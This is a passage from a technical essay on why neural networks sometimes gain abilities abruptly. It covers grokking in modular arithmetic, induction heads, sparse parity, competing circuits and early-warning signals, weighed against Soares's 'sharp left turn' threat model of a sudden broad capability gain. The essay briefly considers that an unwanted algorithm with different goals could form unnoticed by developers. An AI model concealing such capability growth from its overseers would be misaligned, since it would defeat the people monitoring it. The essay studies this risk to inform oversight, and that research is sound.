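The exact solution needs specially arranged starting weights, so Saxe and colleagues compared it with simulations that started from ordinary small random weights, using 32 items with a family-tree structure and 1,000 features each. The simulated curves followed the formula fairly closely, as did those of a network with a nonlinear operation in its hidden layer, though the researchers warned that this agreement probably depends on the task. They also found that if the patterns start with appreciable strength, even a very deep network learns only a limited amount more slowly than a shallow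 one.

Larger products show a similar pattern, with one exception. When a model has to reproduce a 100-by-100 table of numbers as the product of a single column and a single row, the error first drops as irrelevant parts of the starting weights decay, then stalls, then falls again once the right column and row begin to reinforce each other. If the model instead has 100 columns and 100 rows, and the target needs all of them, the plateau disappears, because some of the random starting vectors are already close enough to something useful and different parts of the target are learned at different times. So a plateau is likely when the result depends on several parts, but having many ways to begin can remove it.

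A harder test is a task that gives no credit for a nearly correct solution. In the sparse parity problem, the input is a list of n values, each +1 or −1, and the right answer is the product of k of them, but the learner is not told which k. A learner that has identified all but one of the relevant values still guesses no better than chance, so the problem seems to require trying combinations until one works. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained many kinds of networks on lists of up to 30 values, of which up to four mattered. Most of the networks stayed at chance for a long time and then quickly learned the rule.

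Selection from a pool probably doesn't explain the jump, because SGD doesn't seem to wander at random until it hits the answer. Random search sometimes succeeds early, but in a million runs Barak and colleagues saw none succeed near the beginning. Wider networks would amount to more guesses at once, yet beyond a certain size they stopped getting faster. Runs from the same starting weights also finished at similar times even when they saw different random examples. The starting weights had therefore largely settled the timing, which is hard to square with a lucky discovery during the run.

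They attribute the jump to steady amplification. With suitable starting weights, the slope of the error differs slightly between relevant and irrelevant inputs, so each update strengthens the right connections a little. They analysed this fully in a simplified network that multiplies k weighted sums, each containing one relevant input. In this network, the slope for each relevant weight is the product of the other relevant weights, as in the four-factor model while w is small. They proved that when k is at least three, the share of training spent with an error of 49 per cent or more approaches 100 per cent as the number of inputs grows.

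Barak and colleagues also found a sign of this progress in ordinary networks. While accuracy was flat, the largest distance any weight had moved from its starting value kept growing, and it grew differently when they trained the network on noise. In two of their wider designs, however, the error on the same task fell steadily from the beginning. Whether an all-or-nothing problem produces a jump or gradual progress can therefore depend on the network's design.

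### Competition inside one model

So far the parts have only helped one another, but different parts of a network may also offer rival ways of doing the same job. Give the model a second component that contributes half as much to the answer for the same strength. Each component is again a product of two equal weights, and both respond to the one error that remains, e = 1 − w₁ − ½w₂. Gradient descent then gives

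dw₁/dt = 2w₁e  and  dw₂/dt = w₂e

If both components start at 0.000001, the first grows by a factor of a million to reach approximately 1. The second grows at half the rate, so it grows by a factor of a thousand, the square root of a million, and ends at 0.001. It stops growing there because almost no error remains to correct. Training does not remove the second component, but it is too weak to matter.

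The dominant component can be identified well before the ability appears. When the first component reaches a strength of 0.01, it is already a hundred times as strong as the other. To finish about level, the slower component would have to start roughly a thousand times larger. Luck in the starting weights can therefore matter a great deal when two mechanisms grow at similar rates, but very little when one grows much faster.

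The competition has the same form as natural selection. Each component grows in proportion to its present size multiplied by its marginal benefit, meaning the amount by which a little more of it would reduce the error. Let p be a component's share of the total strength, f its growth rate, and f̄ the average growth rate of all components, weighted by their shares. Then

dp/dt = p(f − f̄)

Biologists call this the replicator equation and use it to describe how types of organism become more or less common in a population. A type's share of the population rises if it grows faster than average and falls if it grows more slowly, even if its numbers are still increasing. Here the population is the set of components within one network, and their growth rates come from ordinary gradient steps.

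This form depends on the weights being multiplied together. If each component were a single weight, gradient descent would change the two weights in a 2 to 1 ratio and stop at strengths of about 0.8 and 0.4, so neither component would clearly dominate. The whole model moves along a single path in both cases, so knowing that it does so is not enough to tell whether both components will contribute substantially or one will dominate.

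General and specialized mechanisms can also race each other within a network. *The Neural Race Reduction* (Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen, 2022) considers a network that receives several types of input and must convert each into several types of output. The network could learn a separate pathway for every pairing of input and output types, or it could translate every input into a common internal form and produce every output from that form. Both solutions can fit the training data perfectly, but a shared pathway receives a learning signal from every pairing that uses it, so it grows faster and comes to dominate.

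The winner can then handle tasks the network was not trained on. In one example with seven input types and seven output types, the network practised four outputs for each input, or 28 of the 49 pairings, and afterwards handled the other 21 perfectly. In tests with altered photographs and 1,600 pairings, performance on the untrained pairings became nearly perfect once training covered about 40 per cent of the total. Among results from the solvable models, this comes closest to the breadth that the sharp left turn requires, because one mechanism improves many tasks together. But the researchers themselves specified which pathways should be active for each input, and every task is a variation on the same conversion, so the result does not show a skill carrying over between fields as different as physics and psychology.

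### Is gradient descent a kind of natural selection?

The replicator equation describes selection among parts of a model. The proof mentioned earlier is about a whole population instead. It shows that a population under natural selection can move in the same way as a single model under gradient descent, given idealized conditions, including no exchange of genes between lineages.

Under these conditions, a small mutation m changes fitness by approximately m · ∇f, where ∇f is the gradient of fitness. The more a mutation points uphill, the more likely it is to survive. Every mutation has an equally likely mirror image with the same uphill part and the opposite sideways part, so the sideways parts cancel on average, leaving a step along the gradient. A second, less formal version allows large populations whose members exchange genes, provided that every mutation eventually spreads to everyone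 or dies out, which rules out the formation of separate species.

One critic considers the equivalence nearly meaningless. The noise in SGD comes from the choice of training examples, which can link weights to one another. If the slopes for two weights always rise and fall together across examples, SGD will always move those weights together, whereas random mutations will move them independently. The size of the steps also follows a different rule. Fitness is the only thing in the model that distinguishes one direction from another, so the average step unsurprisingly follows its gradient. Almost any local search would count as gradient descent by that standard. The critic also expects that a real population spread across a neural network's error surface would soon split into separate lineages.

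These objections show that the two processes are not identical, and the proof's defender accepts that he did not match their noise. He considers the difference minor because practical versions of gradient descent also vary in their steps. A later result on genetic algorithms, computer programs that imitate evolution, supports the weaker claim that the processes are similar. If a program repeatedly keeps the best of one parent and several slightly mutated copies, its path approximates gradient descent with added noise, except that its steps have a standard length. How much the noise slows it down depends on the number of directions in which the error curves steeply, which may be far smaller than the number of weights.

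The modest claim is enough to weaken the reply to Soares, which linked abrupt change to selection and gradual change to steering. Selection with tiny mutations is also local, and if it follows the two-factor gradient at a comparable pace, it goes through the same plateau and the same rise. In both cases, the shape of the error surface produces the jump.

Gradient descent and natural selection do differ in ways that could affect what a model learns. Imagine a network with two identical modules and a checker that ruins the output whenever they disagree. A random mutation will almost always alter one module differently from the other, so selection will discard it, which protects the modules from change. Gradient descent can change both modules in the same way in a single update, because it calculates a direction for all the weights together. Some readers replied that gradient descent would move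 extremely slowly if the checker allowed only tiny disagreements. Others thought that real modules would never match exactly, so a usable checker would have to be more tolerant. Either way, gradient descent can make coordinated changes that random mutation would seldom find.

In the two-weight model, mutation and selection can sometimes succeed where gradient descent fails. If a and b both start at exactly zero, each slope is zero and gradient descent never changes them. A mutation of finite size might make both weights slightly positive, which reduces the error, and selection would keep it. Random starting weights make exact zeros unlikely in practice, but the example shows a limit on local steering, which has no gradient to follow when an improvement requires two changes at once and neither helps even slightly by itself.

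### Noise, large steps and parts that already exist

Researchers still use deep linear networks because they isolate the effect of depth on learning. *Make Haste Slowly* (2025) builds its analysis of nonlinear networks from them. Zhao cautions in *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) that each theory of deep learning identifies a real mechanism under its own assumptions. The four-factor model assumes exact slopes, very small steps and a single task, and relaxing each assumption changes the results in a different way.

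Noise matters most on the plateau, where the true slope is tiny and the slope estimated from a random batch of examples can easily point the wrong way. But over many updates, the random errors partly cancel while the effect of a consistent slope accumulates. This may be why Barak and colleagues saw networks learn parities even when each update used a single example. Noise makes the timing of a jump less certain but doesn't necessarily prevent it.

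Locality guarantees only a limit on how much each step changes the model, and developers loosen that limit when they choose a higher learning rate. The four-factor model remains stable near its solution at any learning rate below 0.5. At a rate of 0.4, it takes about 1,250 updates to reach the rise, then goes from 10 per cent to more than 90 per cent in five. One of those five updates adds about a third of the ability's full strength. Developers of large models have good reasons to avoid updates this large.

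Many developers also use Adam, a version of gradient descent that rescales each weight's step according to the recent size of its gradients. Without noise, Adam would nearly eliminate the plateau in the four-factor model, because a tiny but consistent slope would produce a full-sized step. In the experiments with 100-by-100 tables, however, most plateaus remained under Adam, and one appeared in the case that previously had none. So a plateau derived for plain gradient descent is an uncertain guide to when jumps will happen in practice.

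The plateau also depends on the starting point. If the four-factor ability begins at a strength of 0.1, it reaches halfway after about 1.2 units of time, with almost no plateau. Saxe and colleagues found something similar in their race between pathways, where large starting weights replaced the separate drops in error with a smooth decline. Those networks still learned the trained pairings, but unlike the networks with small starting weights, they did not form the shared pathway and failed on the untrained pairings.

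With real data, a model can also learn some of the parts in advance, because different tasks need the same ones. Suppose training on other tasks has already brought three of the four factors to full strength. The slope for the missing fourth factor is then large from the first update, and the new ability reaches halfway in about half a unit of time, compared with 500 when all four parts start small. One route to a rapid transition in Soares's threat model is a single missing skill that holds back many others. Such a skill would therefore be unlikely to stay missing for long once training rewarded the combination, provided the skill could improve gradually. If the training tasks never required the combination, there would be no slope toward it, and the other parts could keep improving for a long time before anyone found out what they could do together.

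## Grokking in modular addition

The two-weight model can fit its training examples only by acquiring the ability they require. Larger networks can instead memorize the answer to each example and get a perfect training score without learning any general rule. Some of these networks suddenly begin to answer new examples correctly long after they have fitted the training set. Researchers call this grokking. They understand it better than most abrupt changes in training because in one case they have worked out exactly what computation the network ends up performing.

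### A thousand steps to memorize, a million to generalize

Power, Burda and colleagues (2022) first reported the effect in *Grokking*. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network that language models use, to fill in tables of modular arithmetic, in which numbers wrap around like the hours on a clock. The network had about 400,000 weights and received each number as a bare symbol, so nothing in the input showed that 5 comes after 4. The best-known run used division modulo 97, where x divided by y is the number that gives x when multiplied by y, ignoring multiples of 97. They trained the network on half of the equations and tested it on the other half.

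The network trained on half of a table of 9,312 equations and answered that half almost perfectly within 1,000 steps. Its accuracy on the other half hardly improved until about step 100,000 and took close to a million steps to become nearly perfect. With the usual batch of 512 equations per step, the network had by then gone through its training half roughly 110,000 times.

The delay before the network generalized depended heavily on the amount of training data. When the task was to combine rearrangements of five objects, and the network saw 25 to 30 per cent of the table, removing one percentage point of the data lengthened the median time to generalize by 40 to 50 per cent. With larger shares, accuracy on the training and test equations rose more closely together. On some tables, the network failed to generalize. For x³ + xy² + y, it never did so within the training budget, even when it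 saw 95 per cent of the answers.

### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) found out what such a network learns. They trained a one-layer transformer to add modulo 113, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. Every step used all the training pairs, so one step was one epoch, or full pass through the data. They also used weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step unless the training examples push it back up. Accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100 per cent after around 10,000 epochs.

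The trained network adds numbers by rotating around a circle:

1. It turns each number a into an angle, wa, and represents the angle by its cosine and sine. Here w = 2πk/113, and the whole number k, called the frequency, determines how many times the numbers 0 to 112 wind around the circle.
2. It combines the two angles with the school formula cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb), and a similar formula for the sine.
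3. It scores every possible answer c by cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is the correct sum.

One frequency would give the right answer only a narrow lead. With k = 14, an answer wrong by 8 scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. The network adds the scores from five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If all five count equally, the right answer scores 5 and the one wrong by 8 scores only about 1.4. Nanda and colleagues confirmed that the network depends on these frequencies by deleting parts of its output. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing all the others improved it slightly.

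Once they knew the finished mechanism, they could look for it in earlier versions of the network, using two progress measures. Restricted loss is the network's error when its output keeps only the five key frequencies, so it falls as the circular method becomes usable. Excluded loss is the error on the training pairs when the output loses those five frequencies, so it rises as the network comes to rely on the circular method for pairs it had memorized. Together the measures divide training into three phases.

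| Phase | Epochs | Loss on unseen pairs | Restricted loss | Excluded loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memorization | 0 to 1,400 | high | high | falls |
| Circuit formation | 1,400 to 9,400 | high and flat | starts to fall | rises |
| Cleanup | 9,400 to 14,000 | drops suddenly | keeps falling | levels off |

So the general circuit was largely in place before the test score rose. The score probably stayed low because the memorizing parts still added arbitrary amounts to the output for unseen pairs. Weight decay then removed those parts, since they were no longer needed and added a lot to the total size of the weights.

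So only the score on unseen pairs jumped. One mechanism did replace another, but the new circuit took 8,000 epochs to form and the old one took up to 4,600 more to disappear, together most of the 14,000 epochs. The change would look like a selection-like jump only to someone who tracked only test accuracy. The replacement may be faster on other tasks. In the sparse parity problem, where the answer depends on a few hidden inputs, Merrill and colleagues found in 2023 that a small group of neurons grew rapidly around the time of the jump while most of the others shrank.

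### Two algorithms at once

Before this work, a plausible explanation of grokking was that a network memorizes its data, then drifts among the many weight settings that fit the data equally well until it reaches the general rule by chance. Beren Millidge suggested something like this in 2022. That would be a slow search through candidates, which would make grokking look much more like selection than steering.

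The essay *Visible loss landscape basins don’t correspond to distinct algorithms* draws the opposite lesson from the reverse engineering, arguing that the network builds both algorithms almost from the start. The gradient points mostly toward memorization but also slightly toward the general method, so each step improves both. Memorization determines nearly all of the output at first. Once the general method is accurate enough that relying on it no longer hurts performance, the network quickly switches to it. The method's remaining errors then affect the output directly, which makes them easier to correct.

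The measurements support most of this account, but Nanda and colleagues found no use of the key frequencies in the first 1,400 epochs, a tenth of the time to the end of cleanup. The circuit may already have been growing too weakly to detect, as a product of small weights would, but their measurements don't show this. They also think that weight decay probably drove circuit formation. If so, much of the steady pull toward the general method came from the pressure to keep weights small rather than from errors on the training pairs.

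The result fits the local-steering view of how training proceeds, since training moved a single network along one path with no lucky discovery at the end. But it limits what one can infer from that view, because the network contained a second mechanism that its answers did not reveal. One commenter on the essay describes a network as a grab bag of subnetworks that training strengthens or weakens in "a sort of evolutionary process". A lookup table is easy to build piece by piece because each stored answer helps immediately, whereas the general method for modular addition works only once many details are right. The lookup table therefore comes first, even if the general method eventually replaces it.

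The essay makes a more controversial claim about basins, which are regions of possible weights from which downhill steps all lead to the same low point of the loss. It argues that the common picture, in which each algorithm has its own basin and training ends in whichever is easiest to fall into, wrongly predicts what happens in grokking. According to the essay, the network was building the other algorithm while it was also moving down what looked like the memorization basin.

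A critic in the comments answered that this uses the word "basin" too loosely. On a strict definition, all points in one basin must carry out the same computation, including the same intermediate steps, so each new piece of circuitry takes the network into a different basin. The network would pass through dozens of basins during the plateau and enter the basin of the general method only when grokking ends, so it is never in two at once. Another reader thought the smooth curve for excluded loss was evidence against so many moves. The critic disagreed because the network is adding or removing pieces throughout that curve.

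Much of this dispute is about terminology, since both sides accept that the general circuit forms gradually while memorization still controls the answers. But they disagree about whether basins can predict the outcome. The critic expects the network to end up in the largest basin and stay there, so basin size would help predict the final algorithm. *Grokking as a Phase Transition between Competing Basins* (Cullen, Estan-Ruiz et al., 2026) takes a similar approach, using a measure of how many directions near a solution leave the loss almost unchanged. The essayist doubts that developers could use this approach to keep training near a well-behaved algorithm, since a better-scoring one with different goals might be forming unnoticed. The essayist also warns that the grokking network, unlike most language models, has far more weights than its task needs, so the same process may not occur in those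 models.

### What sets the length of the delay

The most developed explanation, proposed by Vikrant Varma and colleagues in 2023, is that weight decay favors the more efficient of two circuits, meaning the one that gives equally confident answers with smaller weights. A memorizing circuit needs larger weights as it stores more examples, while a general circuit needs weights of about the same size however many examples there are. Above some critical amount of data, the general circuit is therefore more efficient, and weight decay gradually shifts the network toward it.

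This account made two unusual predictions. A network that has already grokked should go back to memorizing if its training continues on too little data ("ungrokking"). Near the critical amount of data, where the two circuits are about equally efficient, a network should improve late but stop well short of perfect accuracy ("semi-grokking"). *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of AI models, reports that experiments confirmed both.

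Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, turned the idea into a formula. Let N be the sum of a network's squared weights, and γ the share of N that weight decay effectively removes per step. The delay between memorizing and generalizing is then proportional to

(1/γ) ln(N when memorizing / N after grokking)

In their experiments, the ratio inside the logarithm ranged from 7.5 to 28.5. With the shrinkage rate they measured in one setting, 0.00141 per step, the formula gives a delay of about 1,400 steps at the low end and 2,400 at the high end. Across 293 runs, the delay was close to inversely proportional to both the weight decay and the learning rate, as the formula predicts. They also prove that, under their assumptions, a delay can occur only if the memorizing solution has the larger weights.

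Those assumptions include weight decay, however, and grokking can happen without it. Power and colleagues used no weight decay in their million-step run. Nanda and colleagues' network, by contrast, never grokked without weight decay or some other pressure toward simpler solutions. An instability in the training method, which Thilak and colleagues described in 2022 and called the slingshot, may explain the difference because it may have a similar effect to weight decay.

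Kumar and colleagues gave another explanation, which Leon (2026) summarizes in *Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Facilitating Grokking in Multilayer Perceptrons*. A network can first fit its data "lazily", by reweighting the more or less random features its layers already compute. If those features suit the task badly, the network generalizes only later, after training has changed them. The delay appears only with a moderate amount of data, enough for the network to eventually learn useful features but little enough that it can fit the data lazily first. Kumar and colleagues demonstrated this using plain gradient descent without weight decay.

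*Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, 2026) reduces the race to a solvable model. Each training example has one weak but perfectly reliable clue to its label and hundreds of random numbers unrelated to the label. In a sample of 400 examples, 360 random numbers happen to match the labels well enough to fit most of the sample quickly. The model's reliance on the real clue is a product of two weights, so it follows nearly the same logistic curve as the two-weight model, and it grows more slowly when the clue is weaker. Training accuracy is high early and test accuracy rises late, even without weight decay. In one experiment, a weight decay of only 0.001 kept the model's reliance on the real clue from ever growing enough for 95 per cent test accuracy.

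Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found grokking even in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum to data. Leon describes a similar result by Das and colleagues for a classifier that separates two groups with a flat boundary. Training soon gets the boundary's angle right but is slow to correct its position. Test accuracy jumps late only if many test examples lie close to the boundary. No new circuit forms in such a case, so a grokking curve is not enough to show that one mechanism has replaced another.

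The delay also depends on choices that seem minor. In *Omnigrok*, Liu, Michaud and Tegmark (2022) trace it to the overall size of the weights. A network with very large weights can fit the training data, but only one with moderate weights also does well on new data, so a network that starts with large weights may fit its examples long before it generalizes. They used this idea to produce grokking on images, language and molecules, and to remove it from the arithmetic tasks where others had found it. In *Grokking vs. Learning* (2025), changing a single multiplier on the weights turned grokking into ordinary learning, and final accuracy usually changed by no more than a few per cent.

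In all these explanations, grokking needs a fast way to fit the training examples and a slower process that leads to the general rule. Weight decay is one such slow process, and in many set-ups it is the most important. But results without weight decay show that it cannot be the whole explanation. Leon concludes that nobody has yet unified the accounts and that some of them may describe the same process at different levels.

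### Luck in a single run

The formula for the delay describes averages much better than individual networks. In *A Systematic Empirical Study of Grokking*, Manir and Rupa (2026) trained the same two-layer network to add modulo 97 five times, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes a run's random starting point. Four runs grokked, after delays of 20,000, 26,000, 32,000 and 210,000 steps. The fifth had not grokked when training stopped at 400,000 steps. A four-layer version grokked with none of the five seeds, and an eight-layer version with extra stabilizing connections grokked with three. Manir and Rupa found that grokking happened only within a narrow range of weight decay. Too little left the network memorizing, and too much stopped it from learning the task properly.

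An even smaller influence, the rounding of numbers, can change whether a network groks. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a transformer with fewer than 12,000 weights and repeated each run with a different number of processor threads. This changes only the order in which the computer adds numbers, and therefore how it rounds them, but it changed whether the network grokked in 49 of 300 cases. Moving the calculation to another type of processor changed the outcome in 19 of 100. The overall share of runs that grokked stayed about the same in both comparisons. Three striking effects that Ootani had seen in single runs turned out to be due to chance, including one in which a task had looked too hard for the network.

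Training can be sensitive to rounding errors even if growth is steady. If a run is close to the dividing line between success and failure, a tiny early difference can put it on either side, as with closely matched components in the solvable model. But this sensitivity limits what a developer can learn from a previous run, because an identical network trained again may jump much later or never.

### A warning in the curvature

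Nanda and colleagues took the five key frequencies from the finished network, so their progress measures give no advance warning. They write that they have no general way to predict when a jump will come. Networks can also solve modular addition by more than one method. Ootani's small model, for example, generalized without arranging the digits on a clean circle, so a developer watching for that circle would have missed the generalization.

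Xu (2026), in *Low-Dimensional and Transversely Curved Optimization Dynamics in Grokking*, tested a signal that requires no knowledge of the mechanism. Xu updates the network on one batch of training data, A, and then on another, B, then repeats this from the same starting point with the batches in the opposite order. Both orders lead to the same weights if the slope of the loss is the same everywhere nearby, but to different weights if the surface is curved. The commutator defect measures this curvature as the distance between the two results divided by the product of the lengths of the two steps.

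Xu dated the warning from when this measure exceeded both ten times its early value and a fixed minimum. In all 12 runs at the standard learning rate (four arithmetic operations with three seeds each), this happened before the network reached 90 per cent accuracy on unseen examples. The lead ranged from 600 to 1,600 steps and averaged 1,117, while grokking itself typically took 1,900 to 3,400 steps.

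Slower training gave more notice. Over a range of learning rates, the 43 runs with a detectable warning fitted a power law:

lead time ∝ (time to grok)^1.27

If grokking takes twice as long, the warning's lead time is about 2.4 times as long. The warning came with 24 per cent of the wait left at a high learning rate, and with 95 per cent left at the lowest, where grokking took about 136,000 steps. The law cannot hold much beyond that range, because for a run ten times longer it would place the warning before the start of training. A very early warning also gives little idea of when the jump will happen, so Xu's signal is most useful as a sign that something is changing.

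Even that sign can be false, because curvature also grew in networks trained on two other operations, which never grokked at any learning rate. It reached 30 to 50 times its early value in those networks and more than 500 times in the ones that grokked, but the curves overlapped early on, when a warning would have been most valuable. When Xu pushed networks along the curved directions to raise the curvature measure artificially, they grokked no sooner, which suggests that the curvature accompanies grokking without causing it.

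Truong and colleagues give a formula that predicts, when a network finishes memorizing, how much longer it will take to generalize. The average error is about 35 per cent, which would be good enough for planning, but using the formula requires knowing that a general solution exists and that weight decay will lead to it. A developer of a large model who sees no progress on some task usually doesn't know either of these things.

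### Small data and many passes

One reasonable objection is that grokking happens only with tiny datasets. Developers train language models on vast amounts of text and repeat little of it, so a model has few chances to memorize all of its data and then keep training on it. Experiments by Power and colleagues and by Nanda and colleagues partly support this objection. In both, the gap between training and test performance shrank or vanished when the network trained on enough of the table.

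But even with ample data, Nanda and colleagues saw loss fall sharply some way into training, on the training and test pairs at the same time. Scarce data therefore explains why a network can score perfectly on its training data before it generalizes, but not why the general circuit has such a sudden effect once it has formed. That suddenness matters more to the sharp left turn.

A larger network doesn't remove the delay either. Ootani (2026), in *Small Enough to Know Everything*, trained networks with 12,000, one million and 50 million weights on the same arithmetic tables. On the basic task, the median time to grok rose with size, from 700 epochs to 900 and then 2,300. The tables had only 100 entries, so the experiment tests the effect of a larger model but doesn't show what would happen with richer data.

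The most direct evidence from language is a study of grammar by Muckatira, Shivagunde and colleagues (2026), *A Pre-Training Analogue of Grokking in Language Models*. They trained models with 35, 60 and 130 million weights on about 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words) of web text. Every 100 training steps, they tested whether a model gave a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a nearly identical incorrect one, such as "the cats sleep" over "the cats sleeps". They then divided the test pairs by whether the key phrase had appeared word for word in the training text.

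For five kinds of grammatical rule, the 60-million-weight models reached 80 per cent accuracy later on unseen phrases than on seen ones. The lag was longer than random divisions of the same test pairs would normally produce. A sixth rule that met the study's criteria showed no lag. Muckatira and colleagues also criticize earlier reports of grokking in pretraining, including one that left it unclear when the ability had developed because it tested models only after additional training.

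This shows that models can handle familiar cases before they apply a rule more widely, even when they repeat little text. It is weaker evidence for grokking in the original sense. The study did not show that the models had memorized the familiar phrases before they learned anything general, and phrases that occur in web text may be easier only because they contain more common words. The researchers also chose rules on which they could see improvement within 2,000 steps, so the study can't show how common such lags are.

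These experiments also don't show the breadth that Soares describes. A network that groks addition modulo 113 gains no skill outside that addition table. In the grammar study, the lag was fairly short for regular subject–verb agreement and longer for irregular past participles. This looks more like separate rules developing at different rates than like one general improvement in all of them at once.

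## Induction heads and other sudden steps in language-model pretraining

Language models go through at least one sudden change that helps with almost every kind of text. It happens early in pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a model learns to predict the next token of ordinary writing. Researchers studied the change most closely in models that never saw the same text twice, so it doesn't depend on many passes over a small dataset, as grokking usually does.

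### Copying what came next last time

The change involves attention heads, the parts of a transformer that carry information from earlier tokens to later ones. An induction head is an attention head that continues a repeated pattern. Given the sequence

A B C D A

it raises the probability that the next token is B, because B followed A before. This takes two heads in different layers:

1. A head in an earlier layer adds to each token a record of the token before it, so B now carries the information that it came after A.
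2. When the model reaches the second A, a head in a later layer matches it against those records, finds B and copies it into the prediction.

The rule works for any A and B, including random tokens that never appeared together in training, so it is a small algorithm rather than a stored list of common phrases. It also resembles the two-weight model, because neither head can continue the pattern without the other.

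Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 transformers, ranging from one layer to 40 layers and 13 billion weights, through one training run each. They measured in-context learning, the improvement in a model's predictions as it has more of a text to draw on, by comparing the loss on the 500th token of a passage with the loss on the 50th. At first, the loss on the 500th token was lower by less than 0.15 nats (the unit of loss when it is calculated with natural logarithms). The gap then grew to about 0.4 nats and stayed there for the rest of training. This means the probability a model gave to a typical 500th token rose from at most 1.16 times what it gave to a typical 50th token to about 1.5 times.

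In the larger models this happened between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens, or one to two per cent of the way through training. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the overall loss curve has a visible bump there. Some predictions got worse after the change. For example, in the opening of *Harry Potter*, "Mrs Dursley" appears twice before the first "Mrs Potter", where the models wrongly predicted "Dursley" again.

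Whether this counts as a selection-like jump depends partly on how long training continues afterwards. In large models, the change takes up about one per cent of the training run. The small models trained on only 10 billion tokens, and their change lasted from about 1 to 3 billion tokens, a fifth of the run. The length of the change in large models is also uncertain, because Olsson and colleagues saved those models only each time the token count doubled, and 2.5 to 5 billion tokens is a single doubling.

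### Do induction heads cause the improvement?

The shared timing is only correlational evidence, since both changes could follow from something else, such as the model first becoming able to combine computations from different layers. Two experiments provide stronger evidence. In one, Olsson and colleagues altered the architecture so that each head could mix information about a token with information about the one before it, which builds in the first step of the algorithm. One-layer models normally never develop much in-context learning, but with this alteration they did, and two-layer models developed it earlier than usual.

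In the other experiment, the researchers removed attention heads from small trained models, more than 50,000 times, and measured the damage. In models with only attention layers, they traced almost all in-context learning to the induction heads. In small models that also had feed-forward layers, the induction heads clearly contributed, but interactions between the two kinds of layer made it hard to judge how much. The researchers did not run this test on the large models.

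The evidence that induction heads produce most in-context learning is therefore causal for small models and mainly correlational for large ones. In large models, these heads also appear to be flexible. In the 13-billion-weight model, one head that copies random sequences also matches words across English, French and German. Another matches phrases such as "July lion" to earlier phrases that pair a month with an animal, and it places about 65 per cent of its attention on the right examples in such problems.

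Even in small models, the sharp rise can occur without a sharp change in any one head. *Understanding AI from the Inside* describes controlled experiments in which many heads gradually came to behave like induction heads, and their contributions added up to an abrupt improvement in the model as a whole.

Induction heads apply much more broadly than the circuits in grokking experiments, because names, phrases and formats recur in almost every text. They are closer to the wide generalization in Soares's claim 1 than addition on a circle is. But the in-context learning score after the change was about the same in a two-layer model as in the largest one, and two-layer models are not competent at physics or anything else Soares worries about. A general mechanism can therefore appear suddenly without general competence. The larger concern may be what the mechanism makes possible later, since in-context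 learning lets a model's behaviour change in use while its weights stay fixed. Olsson and colleagues warn that this makes behaviour after a long input harder to anticipate.

### Grammar arrives in two steps

A second early example comes from masked language models, which learn by filling in hidden words instead of predicting the next one. In *Sudden Drops in the Loss*, Chen, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2023) trained one such model, BERT, on books and Wikipedia from three random seeds. The loss fell steeply between about 20,000 and 30,000 steps, roughly 3 per cent of the 300,000 steps they analysed. As the drop began, certain attention heads abruptly started to connect grammatically related words, such as a verb and its object. Later in the drop, the model became much better at telling grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones.

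Chen and colleagues tested whether the second change depended on the first by adding a penalty to the loss that discouraged attention between grammatically related words. With the penalty, neither jump clearly occurred. After 100,000 steps, the penalized models preferred the grammatical sentence 67 per cent of the time, compared with 74 per cent for ordinary models and 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers describe the attention structure as necessary for handling complex grammar. On these figures, it is necessary for the full ability, but the penalized models still learned a good deal of grammar without it.

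When the penalty suppressed the grammatical connections, the loss dropped sharply much earlier, at about 6,000 steps. The model had switched to a rival strategy, probably using all the words in a passage regardless of how close they were to the gap. After 100,000 steps, a model penalized for only 3,000 steps had a slightly lower loss than a normally trained one (1.75 instead of 1.77), though this advantage faded with longer training. Keeping the penalty well past the switch permanently prevented the sudden growth of grammatical attention. Lifting it in the middle of the switch produced the worst models.

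These results are consistent with mechanisms competing inside a single network, where an early lead for one can shut out another. They also show that developers can redirect a sudden change if they act before it starts, and that acting during it can do lasting damage. Chen and colleagues knew what to penalize because linguists had already described grammatical relations and earlier researchers had found attention heads that follow them.

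### Fifty runs of the Pythia models

One run per model, or three seeds, can't show how much the timing of a jump depends on luck. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, using Pythia, a family of open language models. They used ten random seeds for each of five model sizes, with 14, 31, 70, 160 and 410 million weights. Each run lasted 143,000 steps, with a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for nearly all of it.

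They tested four simple abilities: repeating a string, completing a word that had appeared earlier, continuing a numbered list, and predicting "Mary" as the end of a sentence in which John gives something away. They tested each ability with a single prompt and counted it as present once the model's most likely next token was the right one.

All ten models with 160 million weights and all ten with 410 million learned to repeat the string, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models learned it earlier on average, but models of the same size learned it at very different points in training. Baherwani and colleagues tracked the probability a model gave to the right token. It stayed very low until one checkpoint and was much higher at the next, so the rise took at most about 1,000 steps, or 0.7 per cent of the run. Because probability can rise by any amount, the jump is not caused by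 scoring answers as simply right or wrong.

The attention patterns of several heads became sparse between the same two checkpoints. These heads had spread their attention almost evenly over the text, and now concentrated it on the few tokens that mattered. To test whether this caused the jump, the researchers took the last checkpoint before the ability appeared and replaced the attention patterns of selected heads with those from the next checkpoint, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance, and replacing fewer recovered less.

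The rest of the network was therefore ready, and only the right attention patterns were missing, like the fourth factor in the solvable model. But the new patterns came from at most 1,000 steps later, so the experiment does not show that anyone could have drawn out the ability long in advance. The researchers also chose the 16 heads whose replacement had the largest effects.

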